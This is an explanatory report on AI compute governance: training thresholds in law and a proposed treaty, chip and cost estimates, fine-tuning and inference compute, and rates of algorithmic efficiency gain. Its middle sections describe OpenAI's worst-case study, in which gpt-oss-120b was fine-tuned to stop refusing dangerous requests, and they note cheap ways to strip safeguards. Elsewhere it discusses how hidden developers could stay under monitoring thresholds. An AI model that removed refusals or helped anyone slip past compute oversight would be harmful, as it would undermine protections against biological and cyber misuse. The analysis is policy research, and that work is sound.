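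It would help to know the training compute of the smallest model found to be dangerous, but developers rarely publish both a model's training compute and whether it was found to be dangerous. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that in July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology, which OpenAI defines as meaning that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train ChatGPT Agent.

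Showing that a model is safe is harder still. Machine-learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). In the same month, February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

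### Thresholds in law and in a proposed treaty

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The Act allows the threshold to be changed but gives no formula for doing so. Some researchers have recommended raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP.

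California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above that threshold must publish how they govern their AI work and limit its risks. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used the same threshold for its reporting requirements.

None of these rules forbids anyone to train a model, and all of them rely on developers to report their own compute honestly. That may be enough for a company that operates openly, but a developer in hiding would not report.

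Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty with much lower limits and actual bans. They and Barnett work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones would not. It would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model.

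Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities than compute, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before its developer trains it. They chose a deliberately cautious threshold of 10²⁴ because they expect models below it to be safe with the methods of 2025, and because it leaves some room for better methods. By their count, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025.

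The treaty would also require any linked group of chips larger than 16 H100e (worth about $500,000) to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. They would take two years to reach 10²⁴, so a secret training run on a permitted cluster would be very slow. But they would reach the 10²³ limit on further training in only about ten weeks, so the limit on cluster size does much less to stop someone from adapting an existing model.

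### From operations to chips

These thresholds can be converted into numbers of chips. Take an H100 with a speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly its 16-bit peak, and assume that training achieves 40% of that. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

Dividing a model's training compute by this figure gives the number of chips its developer would need to train it in 100 days. The costs below assume $3 per chip-hour, which is between the transaction and advertised prices of an H100 in October 2026.

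| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Rental cost | Threshold at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 3 | $21,000 | Proposed treaty: approval required |
| 10²³ | 29 | $210,000 | Proposed treaty: ban on further training of existing models |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | $2.1 million | Proposed treaty: ban on new training |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | $21 million | EU AI Act |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | $210 million | California's SB 53 |
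| 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | $1 billion | None |

A developer would need half as many chips if it could train in 8-bit arithmetic at the same fraction of peak speed, or if it could wait 200 days. Newer chips reduce the count further.

The table covers only a single training run that works the first time. Developers also use compute for experiments, failed runs and models they never release. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* covers OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If the final run accounts for less than half of compute spending, the total is more than twice the cost of that run. A developer who copies published methods could skip some experiments, but probably not all.

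### Training compute of actual models

Developers often disclose a model's size and the amount of text they trained it on, even when they don't disclose its compute. The usual estimate is then

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only a small part of the model for each token, so only the active parameters count. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, uses this rule and calls the result "an estimate, not a measured total".

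The Chinese developer DeepSeek released two open-weight models in 2026 that illustrate the method. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. The smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, with 13 billion active, and its pretraining covered 32 trillion tokens. The estimates are:

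V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V4-Flash: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The next table compares these with estimates for other models. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b come from Scher and colleagues, and those for the closed models from Epoch AI.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 720 |
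| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 870 |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1,450 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 2,800 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 1–4 × 10²⁵ | 2,900–11,600 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 0.5–2 × 10²⁶ | 14,500–58,000 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 |

Training compute estimates are much less certain for closed models than for open ones. Epoch labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative". For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it relied almost entirely on comments from Anthropic that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Its estimate ranges from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, about a ninefold difference.

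Figures for two models provide a check on the table's chip counts. DeepSeek's paper on DeepSeek-V3, quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), reports 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. That is equivalent to about 1,160 chips for 100 days, a third more than the 870 in the table. For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours, or about 102,000 chips for 100 days, fewer than the table's 145,000. The table's simple arithmetic seems to get within about 40% of the right number, which is close enough to distinguish a project that needs a thousand chips from one that needs a hundred thousand.

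In mid-2026, Epoch AI described Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although companies that publish nothing may have gone further. It estimates that the run cost $490 million, based on 2025 rental prices of about $2 an hour, and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Over 100 days, that would average about 130 megawatts. These figures rest largely on vague public statements by xAI, but even if they are off by half, nobody could hide a project of this size. Such projects are also no longer rare. The first model estimated to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027.

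DeepSeek-V4-Flash is more worrying for control. In DeepSeek's own tests, which deserve some scepticism, it performs about as well as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks when it can reason at length, but worse on factual knowledge and the hardest multi-step tasks. Yet its pretraining would have taken only about 720 H100s for 100 days and cost roughly $5 million. It used a quarter of the compute that would trigger the EU's extra duties and a fortieth of California's threshold.

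V4-Pro's estimated pretraining compute is also just below the EU threshold. The estimate leaves out later training and some of the arithmetic for long texts, so the total may well be above the threshold.

### How much less fine-tuning needs

People usually put fine-tuning at under 1% of pretraining compute. This is a rule of thumb rather than a measured average, but the formula shows why it often holds. A model has the same number of parameters in both stages, so the ratio of compute equals the ratio of tokens. One percent of V4-Flash's pretraining would be 320 billion tokens, or about two million books. A company that fine-tuned the model on a thousand books would use about 0.0004% of its pretraining compute. That is about seven hours on one H100, although in practice the job would need several chips to hold the model in memory.

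Even the full 1% would require only about seven H100s for 100 days. V4-Pro would require about 28, just within the proposed treaty's limit on further training. A developer who needs so few chips can buy them or rent them from a very small provider.

The best evidence of what such a developer can achieve comes from OpenAI, which studied the question before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing dangerous requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the results with leading open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both fields.

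Removing the refusals was easy. The model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its performance on general benchmarks.

Further training substantially improved scores on many biology tests. The resulting model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and did worse on the others. In outside tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek's best model of the time. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

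Further training in cybersecurity had almost no effect. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks that required a long series of steps, every model, including o3, failed every time unless it received hints.

OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open-weight models, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

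OpenAI had an interest in finding that its model was safe to release, but the study was generous to the attacker, assuming technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget. The study doesn't report how much compute the training used. At $2 an hour, $1 million would buy 500,000 H100-hours, or about 210 chips for 100 days. At the efficiency assumed in the tables, that would provide 7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 14% of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120b. Reinforcement learning usually achieves less of a chip's peak speed, so the real percentage would be lower, but probably still well above 1%. An attacker with $9 million could in principle have paid to train the model from scratch, although Wallace and colleagues assume that the attacker can't.

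The study could also have missed capabilities because its training data were limited, its tools were basic, and most of its tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them.

### Refusals, knowledge and skill

A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. It acquired the relevant knowledge in pretraining, and its developer later trained it to decline certain requests. Further training can undo the refusals with little compute because it doesn't have to teach the model anything new.

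Knowledge that was never in the training data is harder to supply, because someone has to collect it and the model has to learn it well enough to use it. General skills are harder still, because a model develops them over an enormous range of text and tasks. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, the model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up too soon on promising approaches, problems that had little to do with hacking. It had already been trained extensively in these general skills, and a little more practice on hacking puzzles didn't fix the problems.

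The biology results fit this explanation. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing the model's refusals and letting it use a web browser, which allows it to look up some of the knowledge it lacks. A gap in the training data is therefore a weaker safeguard when the missing facts are on the public internet than when the model lacks practical know-how that nobody has written down.

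The evidence on filtering training data is mixed. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related text in gpt-oss's pretraining data, but the model performed about as well in biology as a similar model with no such reduction. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, found that filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data made open-weight models harder to tamper with. The results are compatible because a model may still learn most of what it needs when half the text is removed, but not when nearly all of it is.

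Closed models can also be fine-tuned. Many developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and in 2024 researchers used it to remove safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as from the open-weight Llama 2, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). A company that runs such a service can inspect the training data, test the resulting model or close the account, but it can't do any of this when someone fine-tunes a copy on their own machine.

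The main weakness of the OpenAI study is now its age. It shows how little fine-tuning added to one model in 2025, and an attacker today would start from a much better one. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed models. That probably puts it well ahead of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. If the original model already has the dangerous skill but refuses to use it, an attacker needs only the kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued.

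### When later training is expensive

The 1% rule works less well for reasoning models. Developers now improve these with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training program rewards successful attempts. Most of the compute goes into generating the attempts. A long attempt at a difficult problem may use tens of thousands of tokens and provide no training information except that it failed.

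DeepSeek-R1 is an early example. DeepSeek made it by training V3 further to reason, and Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, compared with 3 × 10²⁴ for V3. Both figures are rounded, so their difference is only a rough guide, but the extra training probably took far more than 1% of V3's compute. xAI went much further with Grok 4, suggesting a little ambiguously in its launch presentation that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pretraining.

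V4 also needed a complicated series of later stages. DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, and then combined their skills in a single model. An attacker who wants one narrow skill can start from the finished model without repeating all of this. But making a model substantially better at long, difficult tasks may take hundreds of chips rather than seven.

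### Running one copy or many

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett gives a figure of 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train a frontier model and "only a few" to run it. The minimum number of chips depends mostly on memory, because together they have to hold all the parameters, including those inactive for a given token. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, V4-Flash takes up about 142 gigabytes, which two H100s could just hold. V4-Pro takes up 800 gigabytes and needs at least ten H100s. The largest open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At 4 bits per parameter, it would need at least 18 H100s, slightly more than the proposed treaty would allow outside a monitored facility.

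Older chips can run AI models at useful speeds. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes tests of the model on a single server with four older AMD accelerators. The server produced about 89 tokens per second for one user, much faster than most people read. With 64 users at once, it produced 1,327 tokens per second in total, or about 21 for each. A server small enough to fit in a cupboard could therefore run 64 copies of an AI worker, if each needed no more than about 21 tokens per second.

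A project that needs many copies of the model requires far more hardware. Suppose a developer wants 10,000 copies to search for software vulnerabilities for ten weeks, each at 21 tokens per second. At 64 copies per server, this would take 157 servers with 628 accelerators. That is almost as many chips as it would take to train the model in 100 days, although these chips are slower than H100s. The developer would also face strong competition for the chips, because Epoch AI found in 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them.

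Long tasks make it harder to run many copies of a model at once. As a model works, it stores information about the text so far in its KV cache. When each copy is processing a million tokens, these caches can take up so much memory that far fewer copies fit on a server. DeepSeek designed V4 partly to solve this problem. At a million tokens, V4-Pro's cache is 10% of the size of its predecessor's, and each new token takes 27% as much arithmetic. For V4-Flash, the figures are 7% and 10%.

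However, the developer could split the 10,000 copies among dozens of small providers, with a few servers at each, and lose only a small part of the work if one provider closed the account.

### Reasoning for longer instead of training for longer

Developers can also use compute at run time to make up for a smaller training run. A model may write thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts at a problem and choose the best. Each extra token takes compute, which the developer needs only while running the model.

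*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training but might take only 10²⁴ with enough reasoning at run time. In the table's terms, the training cluster would shrink from 29,000 H100s to 290. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and the true trade-off between training and run-time compute probably varies a lot from task to task.

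A simple calculation shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, while training takes about six per token of training data. The total compute for running a model therefore equals its training compute only after it has written three times as many tokens as it was trained on:

2 × parameters × tokens written = 6 × parameters × tokens in training

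For V4-Flash, that would be 96 trillion tokens, which the 157 servers in the example would need almost 15 years to generate. The chips spend much of that time waiting for memory, so a count of operations understates the hardware time that inference takes. A large company with hundreds of millions of users may well save money by training a better model that gives short answers. A small group with one project and no customers has more reason to train less and have the model generate longer reasoning.

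Longer reasoning did not close V4-Flash's gaps in factual knowledge and complex tasks, and OpenAI's tests point to similar limits. In biology, asking gpt-oss the same question many times and taking the most common answer didn't help. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. Repeated attempts help much more when the model can check whether it has succeeded, as with a puzzle that has a definite solution, than when it lacks a fact and can't tell a good guess from a bad one. Hundreds of failed attempts against a real computer system would also probably attract attention.

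The EU threshold doesn't count inference, and neither did the one in the revoked US order. A developer could therefore stay below a training threshold and make up some of the lost capability by using more compute at run time, without breaking any rule. Barnett says that if a dangerous capability takes a very large amount of compute to run, only the owners and customers of large clusters will be able to use it, and governments may already be monitoring those clusters. If it takes only a little, a government would have to monitor clusters of a dozen chips or fewer, which Barnett thinks may be too difficult.

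## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

A capability that takes thousands of chips to train today will take fewer later. Researchers find training methods and data that get more out of each operation, and chip designers make each operation cheaper. Barnett cites estimates that better methods and data alone divide the compute needed for a given capability by between 3 and 60 every year. At 3, the number of H100s needed to train a model of a given capability in 100 days would fall from 29,000 to 290 in a little over four years. At 60, the same drop would take just over one year.

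### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with two functions. A developer spends *i* dollars on training and gets *b* operations for them. Those operations produce a model with performance *p*:

*b* = *f*ₕ(*i*)

*p* = *f*ₐ(*b*) = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The function *f*ₕ is hardware price-performance, or how many operations a dollar buys, and *f*ₐ is algorithmic efficiency, or how much performance the developer gets from those operations. Both improve over time, so the same input gives a better result next year than this year. Performance is something measurable, such as accuracy on a test. Capabilities are the problems a model can solve in the real world, and they may appear suddenly as performance rises.

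Suppose that better chips and methods together make each dollar go *a* times as far after a year. If spending *i* gives performance *f*(*i*) this year, it gives *f*(*a* × *i*) next year. A developer can then match this year's performance by spending only *i*/*a*, because *f*(*a* × *i*/*a*) = *f*(*i*). Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. In what they call the performance effect, a developer who still spends *i* gets *f*(*a* × *i*), which is higher than *f*(*i*) as long as more compute improves a model.

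The idea comes from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, who worked it out for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). They concluded that large companies would only partly lose their advantage if AI systems could learn from fewer examples, because the companies with the most data would also get better systems.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Three developers spend $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000 on training, and the cost of reaching a given capability falls tenfold every year. One capability costs $1 billion at the start, so only the first developer has it. The second can afford it after two years and the third after four. By then the first developer, still spending $1 billion, is training models that would have cost $10 trillion at the start. It has kept its lead and will probably be the first to discover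 any new capabilities those models have.

Actual training costs have also fallen quickly, though by less than tenfold a year. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. These declines reflect cheaper chips as well as better methods.

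The basic model assumes that developers never change their spending, all know the same methods and use only AI models they have trained themselves. The first two assumptions understate the leaders' advantage, because AI companies' spending on training compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest companies, and those companies increasingly keep their best methods secret. Other developers can use open-weight models, so the third assumption understates what they can do.

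Leaders can also lose their advantage when a task has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one now adds very little. Some dangerous capabilities may be similar. A model that can guide a novice through making a weapon stays dangerous however far ahead the leading models are, and the leaders' advantage helps only if their better models can defend against it. Pilz and colleagues think that may work in cybersecurity, where a defender can find and fix weaknesses first. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model may not find a cure for what a weaker one helped to design.

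### Four ways to estimate the fall

The best-known estimate is a threefold fall each year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who studied hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula that predicts how well a model will guess the next token from its number of parameters, *N*, and the number of tokens in its training data, *D*. They then let each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass:

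effective *N* = *N* × e^(α(*Y* − *Y*₀))

effective *D* = *D* × e^(β(*Y* − *Y*₀))

*Y* is the year and *Y*₀ is a reference year. Training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of e^(α + β) each year. The fitted values imply that the compute needed halved about every eight months, falling 2.8-fold each year and 22,000-fold over the whole period.

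This estimate covers only pretraining. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so it is hard to compare an old model with a new one. The study combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to put all the models on a single scale of capability, *C*. It then related this to training compute, *F*:

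*C* = *k* × log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much a model gains from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods and data. To find *k*, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama. Models of one generation share the same methods, so differences between them should come from compute alone. The average value of *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wanted the same gain from compute alone would have to multiply it by

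e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point in the calculation is *k*, which rests on only twelve models. If *k* is low, compute seems to have contributed little, so the calculation attributes more of the progress to better methods. The first two Llama generations imply that the compute needed falls about fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Allowing for statistical error in each generation widens the range to between 1 (no fall) and 50.

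The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, Scher listed the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The slope of the line shows how fast the training compute needed to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025.

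The estimated rate varies enormously with the score. The compute needed to reach a score of 50 fell about twofold a year, while for a score of 45 it fell 30,000-fold, a figure that shouldn't be taken literally. The median was 16-fold, and an average weighted toward the scores Scher trusted most was about 60-fold. His overall estimate, which also draws on other studies, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

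Scher checked the trend against two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen series. The newer one came out about seven and a half months later, did better on tests, and took about a tenth of the training compute. At a steady pace, the compute needed would fall 40-fold in a year. But the newer model writes much longer answers, so higher running costs for its users offset part of the saving in training.

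The main new estimate in 2026 is a judgement based on these studies. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 study and the one on test results, guesses that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year once later stages of training are included. His 80% range is 2 to 50 times a year, and he says his answer might vary from day to day. Other 2026 estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study, and *From AGI to ASI* uses 3 in its calculations.

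Several other estimates are also close to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three sources with halving times of six to eight months. The three measure different things, so they agree less than they seem to. One is Epoch AI's estimate for training. Another is a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The third is a study of what customers pay to run models, which found that the price of achieving a given test result fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The study attributes a threefold annual fall to better algorithms, after allowing for competition and cheaper chips. This is useful evidence that inference is getting cheaper too, but weak evidence about training.

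### Discovering a capability and copying it

Scher's figures are so much higher partly because they describe how fast other developers catch up with the first to reach a new level. The first developer often spends far more compute than necessary. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to score 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that score about a week later with much less compute. The calculation counts this difference as progress, but it arose because Anthropic had better methods than xAI, not because AI training improved tenfold in a week.

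One commenter on the post argued that the result depended entirely on a few wasteful models like Grok 3. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The weighted average was 44-fold, and the median was still 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim but still thought the method unreliable. Scher predicted that by September 2026 someone would match a leading DeepSeek model from a year earlier with a twentieth of its compute, while the commenter expected about a thirteenth. It is unclear whether either forecast came true.

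The speed of catching up is probably the more relevant measure for a hidden developer, which doesn't need to discover anything if it can copy what others have published. Scher's figures probably still overstate how fast such a group could catch up, because they track the most efficient developer in the world at each moment, and a few people with rented chips would struggle to match DeepSeek's engineers. Test scores may also exaggerate progress, since developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests.

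### Better data and stronger teachers

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not that different. Ho thinks data explains a large part of the gap. Early developers trained on raw web text, but developers now filter it heavily, add text written by other models, and pay for examples of the tasks they care about. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had over $1 billion in revenue in a year.

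A small developer may not benefit much from this, because it can copy a published method for free but not a billion dollars' worth of training examples that their owner keeps private.

But the small developer can get some of the benefit through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, but this was possible only because someone had already trained the larger model. Estimates of training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, which makes distillation look like a huge gain in efficiency.

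Studies differ on whether to count distilled models. Ho and colleagues exclude models known to be distilled, because they want to know how much capability a training run can produce by itself. Scher includes them, because a developer who is catching up will use whatever it can learn from existing models. Scher's choice seems right for estimating what a hidden group could do, though distillation helps a developer approach the teacher model's level and does not normally take it further.

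The hidden group also needs access to the teacher. The company behind a closed model can ban customers who collect its outputs in bulk, though it may not recognise them. Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. The group can avoid this problem by using an open-weight teacher.

### Gains that depend on scale

Some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They took a small modern model, replaced its newer features one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute the model needed. Most features cut compute by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the change in basic design, cut it by a factor of 7.9 in the smallest runs.

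The researchers then trained models at a range of sizes and compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to about 10²² FLOP, which the researchers take as typical of notable models in 2023, gives a ratio of about 350. The largest training runs of that year used far more compute.

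A second gain of this kind came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Developers had been making their models too large for their data, which wasted more compute as training runs grew. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The total gain was 3,360-fold over eleven years, or about 2.1-fold a year. For training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, it was only about twentyfold over the same period, less than the gain from better chips.

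Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have benefited more from better algorithms than small ones have. This is true of the past, but it does little to limit a hidden developer today. Running at 40% of its 16-bit peak, an H100 performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in 25 seconds, which is too little computing to train a model anyone would worry about. The 3,360-fold gain applies at about 10²² FLOP, which three or four H100s can perform in 100 days, so even a very small group can get a gain of that size.

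Dependence on scale could matter more for future improvements. If a new method cut the compute needed by a factor of 100 in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but only by 10 in a run of 10²⁴, the largest developers would move ahead quickly, while a developer with a few hundred chips would gain much less. As the compute needed for a given capability got smaller, it would fall more slowly.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The experiments used models with under 30 million parameters, and the estimates for 2023 extrapolate to training runs many thousands of times larger. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data or the reinforcement learning that developers have come to rely on since 2023. Ho also points out that capabilities improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

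### How long a hundredfold fall takes

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it takes log 100 / log *r* years to fall a hundredfold. The table applies this formula to the estimates so far. The last column also accounts for cheaper hardware, assuming a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | Years until compute falls hundredfold | Years until cost falls hundredfold |
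|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known improvements, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | Test results, without distilled models | 6× | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI | Judgement covering all training | 10× | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Scher, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60× | 1.1 | 1.0 |

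If the compute needed for a given capability fell a hundredfold, a model that needed 29,000 H100s would need only 290. After a second hundredfold fall, it would need about three. Both falls together would take more than eight years at a rate of threefold a year, about five years at sixfold, and just over two years at 60-fold.

The difference between the rows matters less than it might seem, because each estimate is so uncertain. Under Ho's range of 2 to 50 times a year, a hundredfold fall could take anywhere from 6.6 years to 1.2 years. A government could reasonably plan for two or three years, but the fall could also take one year or six.

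Cheaper hardware makes a modest difference. Pilz and colleagues report that the price-performance of chips used for AI doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which is the source of the yearly factor of 1.4. *From AGI to ASI* gives a factor of 1.5 a year for computing in general over six decades. At these rates, hardware alone would take over a decade to make a given model a hundred times cheaper. Chips that work with shorter numbers have added a further gain of up to tenfold, but developers can shorten the numbers only so far.

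The price of computation can also rise for a while, despite its long-term fall. The price of renting an H100, for example, rose by about a third during 2026. Better methods would have made up for this within a few months, even if they reduced the compute needed for a given capability only threefold a year.

These rates may not stay constant. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models what happens as AI systems take over more of the work of AI research. In 49% of his simulations, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. The result depends most on the current rate of efficiency gains, and he notes that existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

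Efficiency gains might also slow if computing power grew more slowly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that all the estimates come from years in which developers were rapidly adding compute. Some of the gains credited to better software may have been possible only because of the extra chips.

### How much compute the improvements took to find

A limit on compute might slow the search for better methods, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much compute this research had needed in the past. He listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, and used the paper that introduced each one to estimate the total operations in the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

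About half of the 36 improvements would still have been possible under a very strict limit, whether that was the total compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or a cluster of eight H100s. Nine needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers could check them without training a full model. But some of these nine needed many chips. The tests of ZeRO, a method for spreading a model over a large cluster, used hardware about as fast as fifty H100s.

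A simple count gives every improvement the same weight, although a few mattered far more than the rest. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the change from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the gain. The Transformer's inventors would have been well within the limit on chips, since they used a single machine with eight chips that together had about a tenth of the speed of one H100.

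The study probably overstates the effect of compute limits in some ways and understates it in others. Researchers under a limit would have used compute more efficiently, run their experiments for longer and chosen ideas that needed less of it, so more than half of the improvements might have survived. But published papers leave out failed experiments, and often the later tests that show whether an idea still works in a large model. A method that saves a lot of compute only at large scale may also look unimpressive on eight chips, and researchers who had nothing bigger might have dropped it.

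The compute needed for each improvement is also growing. It rose about 2.5-fold a year among improvements that needed a significant number of operations. If the trend continues to 2028, a typical improvement will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about a thousand H100s. A compute limit below that level could slow progress more than it would have in the past. But the study covers only pretraining, and developers may be able to improve later stages of training with less compute.

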